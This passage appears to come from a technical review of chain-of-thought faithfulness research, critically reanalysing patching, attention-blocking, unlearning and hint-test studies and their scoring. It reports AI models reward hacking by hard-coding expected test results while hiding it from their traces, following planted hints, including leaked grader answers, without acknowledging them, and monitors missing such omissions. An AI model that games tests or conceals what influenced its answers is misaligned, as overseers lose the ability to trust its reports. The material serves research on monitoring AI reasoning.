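| **Patch gives the predicted answer** | about 640 | 14 |
| **Patch does not** | 111 | about 86 |

The gap between the tests was 20.2 percentage points on two-step items and 6.6 points on six-step items. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, especially on easy items, where people trust fluent reasoning most. They recommend treating text-edit scores as upper bounds on faithfulness.

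Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, answered only 120 of the 250 items correctly in the right format. Patching changed its answer to the predicted one in 54.8% of cases, and text editing did so in 67.6%. Its patching score dropped from 68.4% on two-step items to 29.7% on six-step items, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers interpret this drop to mean that the small model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. But its text-edit score was never more than 19 points above its patching score, so it was also below 50% on six-step items. A weak model may follow the changed step and then make a mistake in one of the remaining lookups, which a flip-to-target test counts as a failure.

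### Why patching gave the lower score

A trace affects an answer when the model rereads it. If changing a word changes the answer as predicted, the answer depends on that word, whoever wrote it. The possibility that the model is just "re-reading" a transcript that someone has altered is therefore not a reason to call the text-edit score too high. The patch is a narrower test of whether the activations at that word after one particular layer carry enough of its content to redirect the answer.

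The control that patches the prompt suggests that some failures come from the method. The paper treats the control's 83% as an upper limit on what any intervention could achieve, but the text edit reached 88.2%, so the 83% is better understood as a limit on this kind of patch. The paper also puts the patching score at about 96% of that limit, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%. If we took 93% as a corrected patching score, it would be higher than the text edit's 88.2%.

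After a patch at layer 8, later positions can still get information about the original word, "Grun", from earlier layers, which the patch does not change. A text edit removes the word from every layer. This difference probably explains only part of the gap, since patching at layer 4, which leaves fewer layers unchanged, raised the score by just 1.4 points. Word length may explain more. The invented words were up to three tokens long, and when the old and new words differed in length, the procedure patched only the part that lined up. Patching every layer at once, with words of equal length, would test whether the gap is an artefact, because later positions would then receive almost exactly the same information as after a text edit.

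The larger gap on easy items also has a less worrying explanation. The patching score hardly varied with the number of steps, so the gap narrowed because text edits succeeded less often on long chains. The number of edits (873 on 224 items) implies that the researchers also tested the last step of each chain, where the word is the answer itself and the model only has to copy it to pass. Last steps make up half the steps in two-step items but only a sixth in six-step items, which would raise the text-edit score on the short items.

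The experiment is still good evidence that Qwen3-4B used most of its written steps on this task, since the two tests agreed on about 85% of them. It is weak evidence that text edits in general exaggerate.

### Scoring lost confidence

Most patching studies measure how much less likely the original answer becomes, as *LIFT* did for text edits. They do not predict a specific answer.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, take activations from a run without a trace and insert them at the trace's positions, one layer at a time. Let Δ_trace be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer, and Δ_control the fall after patching an equal number of random positions outside the trace. Their score for each layer is

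CMI = max(0, Δ_trace - Δ_control) / (Δ_trace + Δ_control)

They set it to 0 if both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 0.5.

Qwen3-4B scored 0 at every layer on about 20 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, although it followed about three quarters of the patches in the lookup task. These results are compatible for several reasons. StrategyQA questions are about real facts, so the model may be able to answer them without writing anything, whereas the lookup task requires it to trace a chain through invented facts. The score is also 0 whenever the control patch does as much damage as the trace patch, even if both do a lot. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also point out that the model may read the trace in early layers and move the information elsewhere, after which patching the trace's positions has no effect.

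Some of the paper's other figures are puzzling. DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, averaged 0.0137, about ten times as much as Qwen3-8B, although one would not expect it to reason more. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. The paper concludes that training for reasoning increases reliance on the trace, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.0820 and the larger phi-4 only 0.0065. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one pair of models and so few questions.

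Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt a step in the text, delete the later steps and read the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. This is a trace edit with an internal measurement, and it inserts no activations. Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the highest other logit, divided by a constant that puts different models on a similar scale. Their score is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

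NLDD = 100 × (m_clean - m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is -50.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored about 96 and Gemma-2-9B scored 61.5. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, Llama scored 20.6, DeepSeek 84.3 and Gemma -52.5, according to the paper's tables. The paper's text swaps the Llama and DeepSeek figures. Gemma answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. Ye and colleagues call it "anti-faithful" and conclude that it does not depend on its trace.

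The negative score does not support that conclusion, because a model that ignored its trace would score about 0. Corrupting Gemma's trace changed its margin by half, so the trace clearly affected the model, though in an unexpected direction. One possible reason is that some corruptions turn "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the correct answer to the puzzle is False, a model that uses its trace could become more confident in False after reaching a negated step. Predicting the answer that each corrupted trace implies would show whether this explanation is right.

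Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage, and say it consistently falls 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task in their table fall in that range. The others run from 63% to 100%, and a horizon at 100% means that the trace mattered through its last step. Because every corruption also deletes the later steps, a low score late in the trace may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough, as the paper acknowledges.

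### Moving activations into a run without a trace

Researchers can also patch activations in the opposite direction, from a run with reasoning into a run where the model has to answer directly. If the direct answer improves, the inserted activations contained useful information.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched hidden states from a run with a reasoning trace into a run that answered directly, one trace token and one layer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the GSM8K problems with a trace and 8.7% without. At least one patch made the direct run produce the correct answer for 99.5% of problems, including nearly all of those where the original trace had gone wrong.

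The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds because the method makes so many attempts. With a 100-token trace, Llama gets about 1,600 patches per problem, and only one has to work. Individual patches succeeded between 22% and 34% of the time, depending on the token's position in the trace, which is still well above 8.7%. When the researchers replaced the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still worked, so most of the effect came from what the activations contained.

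Many patches may have switched the model into reasoning step by step rather than given it the solution. The model would then have solved the problem afresh. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, but those from the numbers going into a calculation succeeded only 13.2% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of the trace, before most of the arithmetic was done, worked best. Patches from words often led the model to write out its reasoning after all, while those from mathematical tokens tended to produce short, wrong answers. A switch into step-by-step reasoning would also explain how a patch from a failed trace could yield a correct answer.

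*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on this result. For each question, it takes the difference between the average of the activations that produced the correct answer and the average of those that did not, and uses it to steer the direct run. This recovers the correct answer on most questions that the model got wrong both with and without a trace. But sorting the activations requires knowing the correct answer, so the result shows directions in which researchers can steer a model, not what its trace contributed.

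Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, moved sparse features instead of whole activations. Once a sparse autoencoder has split an activation into features, an experimenter can swap a few of them and leave the rest. If h_cot and h_direct are the feature strengths in the two runs and S is the set of features to swap, the patched list is

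h_patch = h_cot for features in S, and h_direct for all others

The autoencoder turns this list back into activations, and the experimenter measures the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Features from the reasoning run consistently raised that log-probability in Pythia-2.8B, but in Pythia-70M they had no reliable benefit and often lowered it.

The reasoning in this experiment was three worked examples in the prompt, and the patch applied only to the last token of the prompt at layer 2. The results therefore concern how worked examples affect a model, not the reasoning the model writes itself. In the larger model, patching randomly chosen features often worked better than patching those that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues infer that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Another possible explanation is that they used a separate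 autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Features with the same number in two autoencoders need not represent the same concept, so if the swaps matched features by number, even the top-ranked ones were somewhat arbitrary.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information between positions. On 32 arithmetic word problems, they ran Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without written reasoning, then moved head outputs from the first run into the second. Moving one head's output did almost nothing, but moving the outputs of many selected heads together shifted the model noticeably towards its behaviour with reasoning. Outputs from a different problem also helped, though less, so the heads seem to carry information beyond the numbers in one question.

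The researchers then switched the selected heads off while the model reasoned.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy with a trace | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 21 |
| Selected by patching with real activations | 0% | 0 |
| Selected by patching with random activations | 12.5% | 4 |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 12 |

The heads clearly matter, but the results of the two ways of selecting them differ by four problems. Switching off the selected heads also cut accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.4% to 9.4%. Without these heads, the model dropped the phrase that introduces its answer or mixed in material from the worked example. Dura and colleagues therefore say that the heads support reasoning along with other functions, and that the text of a trace may still be only partly faithful.

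### Blocking attention

An experimenter can also stop the answer from reading part of the text by setting the attention it pays to those tokens to zero. Jia and colleagues use this to measure some of the properties that they think a faithful trace should have:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer. In symbols, H(answer | trace) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- **Completeness:** once we know the trace, the question tells us nothing more about the answer. The mutual information I(question; answer | trace) is close to 0.
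- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

The trace "7 x 6 = 42; 50 - 42 = 8" is sufficient even if the model ignored it. Of the three, only necessity requires an intervention.

To measure completeness, Jia and colleagues block the answer's attention to the question. To measure necessity, they block its attention to the trace. In each case they calculate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the block leaves the answer probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart:

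direct effect = KL( P(answer | question, trace) ‖ P(answer | trace) )

necessity = KL( P(answer | question, trace) ‖ P(answer | question) )

Suppose a model gives 8 a probability of 0.98 and 10 a probability of 0.02. With the trace blocked, it gives each 0.5. The necessity score is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.5), or about 0.60.

One test of the scores used two models whose answers had changed after a hint appeared in the question. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so Qwen was expected to look more faithful. The necessity score ranked the models in the opposite order, probably because blocking the trace, like cutting it short, changes little when the model can also answer from the question. The direct-effect score became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer.

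Jia and colleagues prefer a score based on gradients, which measure how much the model's loss on its answer would change if each input token's representation changed slightly. If gₜ is the size of this effect for token t, necessity becomes the share that belongs to the trace:

gradient necessity = Σ gₜ over the trace / Σ gₜ over the question, trace and answer

This ranked the two models as expected, but with only two models, any score has an even chance of doing so. The paper describes all these scores as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

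Blocking attention also leaves an indirect path from question to answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who blocked Llama's attention to the question in their trace-swap experiments, prove that the block removes the direct attention path. But the activations at the trace's positions remain, and the model computed them while it could still attend to the question. At the position of "42", the activations may already encode an 8 that the model computed from the question. If the model uses that 8 to produce its answer, the information has passed through the trace's positions but not through its words, so a person reading the trace would see no sign of it.

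*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the same technique within a trace. It blocks all later attention to one sentence and measures how the probabilities of each later sentence change. This maps which steps depend on which.

Jia and colleagues also used blocking during training. Their models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing a visible set of tests. The models learned to cheat by storing the expected test results in a lookup table. After ordinary training, their traces almost never revealed this. Blocking the answer's attention to the question during training updates made the traces much more likely to contain the lookup table. So did letting only the trace's positions contribute directly to the updates. The models still cheated, but a monitor could see the cheating in their traces.

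### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that deleting a step from the text leaves the underlying knowledge in the model's parameters, the weights it learned in training, so the model can reconstruct what is missing. They therefore change the parameters instead. After the model writes a trace, they train a copy of the model to forget one sentence, ask the copy to answer without a trace, and repeat this for every sentence. They count the trace as faithful if forgetting at least one sentence changes the answer.

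*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, writes out the training objective. The part that causes forgetting is

L = (2/β) × E[ log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β) ]

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the copy and the original model give to the sentence, E averages over the training targets, and β is 0.1. Training lowers L by making the sentence less likely. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on steps from other questions, to limit side effects.

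Tutek and colleagues compared the unlearning test with Lanham and colleagues' added-mistake test on four models and four question sets. Forgetting a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces. It changed the answer more often than adding a mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations, and they suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane drew the opposite conclusion from their patches, but the two studies measure different things. In the unlearning test, the model answers without seeing the trace, so the trace cannot influence the answer. The test measures whether the trace describes knowledge that the model uses when it answers directly. For this reason, Tutek and colleagues include only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. A trace written to justify an answer the model had already chosen could pass if it cites the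 facts behind that choice.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same test to questions that contain hints.

The main risk is that training a model to forget one sentence may have side effects. Tutek and colleagues checked this with 20 other questions from the same set and found that 94.8% to 99.5% of the answers stayed the same. Overall scores on MMLU barely moved. These effects are small for a single sentence, but a trace has about five sentences, and the test counts a trace if forgetting any one of them changes the answer. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, 95.7% of the other answers stayed the same. If side effects were equally likely on the question being tested, and independent from one sentence to the next, they alone would change the answer in 1 - 0.957⁵, or about 20%, of traces. The measured figure was 30.7%. For Phi-3 on ARC Challenge, the same calculation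 gives about 2%, against a measured 39.1%, so side effects are much less likely to explain that result.

Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model may have several valid ways to reach an answer and lose only one. The score is a lower bound only if the training has negligible side effects. They also found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly a model forgot a step and how often its answer changed, and take this as evidence that the traces are generally faithful. But more forceful training would also cause more side effects, so the correlation doesn't show whether answers changed because the model forgot the step or because of those effects.

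A further check compared traces from before and after unlearning. Depending on the model and question set, the new trace supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases. This is roughly what we would expect, because the researchers had selected cases in which the answer given with a trace had already changed. A more informative finding is that people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer were a poor guide to the step's measured effect on the model (a correlation of 0.15).

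### Backup routes, unnatural states and access

A model may have been using what an experimenter removed even if removing it has no effect, because networks often have more than one way to do the same thing and another route can take over. In an example from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler tokens improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication, though filler did not help the 2023 model that Lanham and colleagues tested. To find the route responsible, the researchers blocked the last stretch of filler from attending to the worked examples, and then to everything before that stretch. Accuracy changed by no more than 1 or 2 percentage points either way, so the benefit evidently did not depend on any single path they blocked.

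An intervention that has an effect may have disrupted the model in some unrelated way. For example, patching can leave activations for 40 at a position where the text contains 42, a combination that would never occur naturally. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that this can make a model fragile in ways unrelated to its reasoning, and that their control patches may not fully correct for it. Flip-to-target tests are less vulnerable to this problem because a disrupted network seldom gives the predicted answer by chance. This protection is weaker on yes/no questions, which have only one other possible answer.

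Finding where an effect occurs also does not show what the activations represent. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the depth of nested brackets from Gemma's activations. The classifiers were right 82% of the time, but Gemma got none of the bracket problems right, so it did not turn the information in its activations into correct answers. A patch that does change the answer may carry the written word, a final answer computed early, or a general tendency to start reasoning. Experimenters can tell these apart only with source runs designed for the purpose, like the one in which the buyer pays 60.

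All these methods require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply them to closed models. As a partial substitute, Jia and colleagues suggest giving a closed model's question, trace and answer to an open model and blocking attention there. They note that the necessity score then measures how the open model uses the trace, which may differ from how the closed model used it. Developers have the weights, but the methods can still take a lot of computing time. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to patch every head at one token position in a model with half a billion parameters. Current reasoning models are far larger and can write traces thousands of tokens long.

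## Hint tests, which change the question and read what the reasoning admits

In a hint test, the tester asks a model the same question twice, the second time adding a cue that favours one answer. If the model's answer changes to match the cue, the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights or control over its reasoning, so outsiders can run it on any model that shows its reasoning.

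Suppose a model answers 8 to the ticket question. The tester then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 10", and the model writes "7 x 6 = 40; 50 - 40 = 10" and answers 10. The first half of this test is causal. The tester added only the remark, so the remark caused the new answer unless the answer changed at random. The second half is an agreement check, which compares this cause with the causes stated in the trace. The trace contains only arithmetic, so it fails the check.

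Hint tests therefore don't fit fully into either family. They also don't show whether the trace affected the answer, because nobody edited the trace. The trace fails whether the model wrote 40 under the professor's influence and then subtracted it, or settled on 10 first and wrote a sum to match.

The score covers only the questions on which the hint worked:

acknowledgement rate = (swayed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all swayed answers)

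An answer is swayed if it matches the hint and the model's answer without the hint did not.

### Rates for reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted biasing features in prompts, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features regularly influenced models' answers, but the traces did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that swayed it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

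Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. Depending on the model, hints swayed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

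Anthropic came to doubt that the test still worked, writing in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less than earlier models, "in some settings essentially not at all". A replication on 30 models, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on...*, found that all of them still followed wrong hints some of the time, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. People designed the experiments, and Redwood Research's automated research system ran them. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, the newer closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full reasoning.

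All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from chance. A correct hint can sway a model only if its first answer was wrong, and some models get such questions right on a second try even without the hint. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 31% of the time. Leaving out questions that a model sometimes solved unaided reduced the median difference to 19 points. *CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using only wrong hints, on open-ended questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by guessing.

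*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to agents, which receive much of their information from tools. The cue was a user's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, and it appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails. The researchers counted how often the model wrote in its trace that it had decided to tailor the answer, which is a stricter measure than counting mentions of the cue.

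All 15 open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated their decision to follow a preference less often when the preference came from a tool and when they had to infer it. They stated it 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Some of this gap may come from chance matches. Each question has only two sides, so an answer can agree with a preference that the model ignored. If models ignore tool results more often than user messages, more of the matching answers in the tool condition will have no decision to report.

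### How the classifier affects the rate

Someone has to decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from his 12 models:

- A keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall rate of 74.4%.
- A pipeline that sent traces without a keyword match to a panel of three language models gave 82.6%.
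- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. It leaves out the keyword search because Young's reported rates for it by hint type average about 82%, which does not fit the overall rate of 74.4%. It also leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which moved the target answer to option A and added no text to search for.

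| Hint | What the model is told | Swayed answers | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags beside the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
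| Unethical | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

On sycophancy hints, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. In a typical example from Young, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this trace because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because it presents the analysis as independent.

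Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's seems better for judging whether the trace is faithful, because the model had answered differently before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim of independent agreement is misleading. But someone checking the trace for outside influence would still learn that the model had seen the professor's opinion.

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67. Young had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which classifier is more accurate.

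The Redwood replication found a similar effect when it changed only the judge. DeepSeek-R1 looked far more faithful than Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the rate was close to their figure with Claude 3 Opus, which is closer in age to the judge they used. Much of the gap between 39% and 74.8% may come from the judge. R1 also followed wrong hints much less often in the replication than in the original study, a difference the researchers could not explain.

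The two judges disagreed about one case, in which R1 had to choose the next step for a competent patient who refused insulin. Leaked grading code pointed to option B, seeking a legal guardian. R1 mentioned the code several times in its thinking but concluded that C, respecting the refusal, was right. Its visible response then argued for B without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had acknowledged the code, but Claude 3 Opus did not. A simple comparison of the thinking with the final answer would have caught the mismatch.

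Rates also depend on whether the classifier is applied to the thinking or the final response. In Young's data, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the final responses. He describes this as models suppressing what they know, but that may be too strong, since a final response to a multiple-choice question often leaves out most of the reasoning.

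### Omitted hints and the verdicts of other tests

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava ask whether a trace that omits a hint should be called unfaithful. They gave three small models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B) questions from ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, or black squares that marked the correct option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When the hint swayed the answer, about 80% or more of the traces omitted it in every combination, and nearly all did with the metadata and the squares.

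On the traces that omitted the hint, they then ran the filler-token test, which replaces the trace with dots, and the unlearning test. The table gives their results for ARC-Easy. The unlearning test covers fewer traces because it requires the model to give the same answer with and without a trace.

| Model and hint | Swayed traces that omit the hint | Of these, filler changes the answer | Of those testable, unlearning changes the answer |
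|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, professor | 1,181 of 1,427 | 45% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-4B, metadata | 2,272 of 2,282 | 19% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B, black squares | 69 of 69 | 49% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 158 of 161 | 39% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, metadata | 160 of 160 | 48% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, black squares | 95 of 95 | 61% | 97% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the unlearning test counted more than half of the testable traces as faithful on all three question sets and with all three hints. But for Gemma on StrategyQA with the professor's hint, neither test counted any of the 83 traces as faithful. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, omitted the hint less often in some settings, as little as 65% of the time. Up to 72% of their traces that omitted it passed the filler test with the black squares, but almost none passed with the metadata, except Qwen's on OpenBookQA.

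These passes are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. A swayed answer is probably easier to change than an ordinary one, because the model gave a different answer without the hint. Disruption from the dots, or side effects of the unlearning, could bring that earlier answer back. The results do show that the same trace can fail a hint test and pass a causal one, so a low acknowledgement rate doesn't mean the traces had no effect.

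The judge that looked for mentions of the hint also performed poorly. Zaman and Srivastava checked it against their own labels on 100 traces and found a precision of 36%, a recall of 31% and an accuracy of 80%. These figures imply that the humans found about 16 acknowledgements and the judge about 14, with only five in common. The judge's estimate of how many traces omit the hint is therefore roughly right, but it was often wrong about which traces mention it. The researchers repeated the two tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the pattern hardly changed.

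### Sampling more traces

Zaman and Srivastava suspected that many traces leave out the hint because any written explanation compresses what the network does. To test this, they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k swayed traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of swayed traces for a question, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma's score came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, the small models' scores barely changed in most cases as k increased. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's hint is incompleteness, because more attempts would not help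 a model that could not report the hint.

The formula produces much of this pattern. If 5 of 50 swayed traces mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.87. If only one trace in 500 mentions it, faithful@16 is about 0.03. A steep curve and a flat one may therefore differ only in the share of traces that mention the hint, and neither curve shows why the other traces omit it.

The paper also attributes omissions to tight token limits, but drawing more samples doesn't give any single trace more room. Chen, Benton and colleagues found longer traces among the omissions, which also suggests that lack of space was not the main problem. A monitor usually sees one trace per answer, so the relevant score is the one at k = 1.

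### Hints that act through the trace

The strongest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case is a mediation analysis of traces that do not mention the hint. Let h be the hinted answer, t the trace written without the hint and t' the trace written with it:

direct effect = P(h | question with hint, t) - P(h | question, t)

indirect effect = P(h | question, t') - P(h | question, t)

To measure the indirect effect on the ticket question, the experimenter removes the professor's remark and pastes in "7 x 6 = 40; 50 - 40 =". If the probability of the answer 10 rises from 0.01 to 0.90, the indirect effect is 0.89. The remark is gone, so it could influence this answer only through the written 40.

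The indirect effect of the professor's hint was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on two of the sets for Gemma, and smaller on two for Llama-3-8B. Metadata hints, which state the answer outright, mostly acted directly, while the black squares mostly acted through the trace. Qwen3-32B was an exception, because its traces made the metadata's answer less likely.

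An indirect effect doesn't rule out post-hoc rationalisation. As with trace swaps, the model may only be copying a conclusion stated in the pasted trace, such as "so the answer is B".

An experiment in *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* partly avoids this by moving a trace to an unhinted prompt a few sentences at a time. The researchers took traces in which a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model followed a hint, a professor's wrong answer, without mentioning the professor. They pasted the opening sentences after the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model generally reached the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more sentences. They infer that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider a step. Because they selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, some of those openings might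 have favoured it without any influence from the hint. Still, the gradual rise is hard to explain if the body of the trace had no effect on the answer.

### Incompleteness and the needs of a monitor

An incomplete trace leaves out something that contributed to the answer, while an unfaithful one misrepresents how the model reached it. If the model in the ticket example really subtracted its written 40 from 50, its trace accurately records the calculation but omits the reason the product came out as 40. If the model chose 10 first, the calculation is a rationalisation. The hint test counts both traces as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava therefore describe it as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and recommend running causal tests alongside it. Jacovi and Goldberg's point that every explanation leaves something out supports their view.

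The obvious reply is that a monitor needs to see the omitted cause. Testers use hints as stand-ins for influences such as a leaked answer key or pressure from a user. A monitor that reads "7 x 6 = 40" sees at most an arithmetic error, whether we call the trace incomplete or unfaithful. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports informal checks, done alongside its sentence-moving experiment, that support this. Other models often accepted the flawed reasoning in the swayed traces, even when they could easily answer the question alone. Gema and colleagues likewise found that two monitor models did worse in the conditions where more answers followed a preference without a stated decision to do so.

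A trace can also reveal that a model used a hint, even if the trace never mentions it. METR, an evaluation organisation, gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem, the trace and the output but not the clue, detected 99.3% of these cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did about as well on clues so simple that the model could use them without writing out any reasoning, even though traces often did not acknowledge them.

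Detection was probably easier here than in the multiple-choice tests. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation, whereas a model can usually write a plausible argument for a wrong option. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

What the traces showed depended heavily on the complexity of the hint. METR examined 21,272 traces in which the model had to reason in writing to use the hint, and found only three that plausibly neither showed that reasoning nor mentioned the hint. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires...* reports a similar pattern across 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without mentioning them at well above the baseline rate, but the rate was close to the baseline for hints that required computation.

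## How often agreement and causal tests give different verdicts

Two tests can give different verdicts on the same trace because one is harder to pass or because they measure different things. To tell which explanation is right, we need results from both tests on the same items, and three studies from 2026 provide at least some of them. Somov and colleagues edited structured traces from which a fixed rule computes the answer, Han and colleagues inserted flawed arguments into the thinking of reasoning models, and Wang, Wang and colleagues removed internal features from the network.

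### Traces with a fixed rule

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on four datasets. They switched off the Qwen3 models' separate reasoning mode, so each model wrote only a structured trace and an answer.

| Dataset | Trace | Rule that gives the answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A checklist of what a student's chemistry answer gets right | Count the items marked True | 1,233 |
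| AVeriTeC | Yes/no answers to questions about a factual claim | Combine them into Supported or Refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | A formal query that checks a claim against a table | Run the query | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short program runs | Finish running the program | 788 |

The researchers changed a model's correct traces to imply a different answer (counterfactual edits) and replaced its wrong traces with correct ones (corrections). The model then wrote only a new final answer. In one CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns 2y. For an input of 3, the trace has y = 4 and the answer is 8. After an edit to y = 7, a model that uses the trace should answer 14.

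Let m be the model's trace, y its answer and C(m) the answer that the rule computes from the trace. Asterisks mark the edited trace and the answer that follows it. The three scores are

F_ID = share of items where y = C(m)

F_OOD = share of items where y\* = C(m\*)

F_Strong = share of items where both hold

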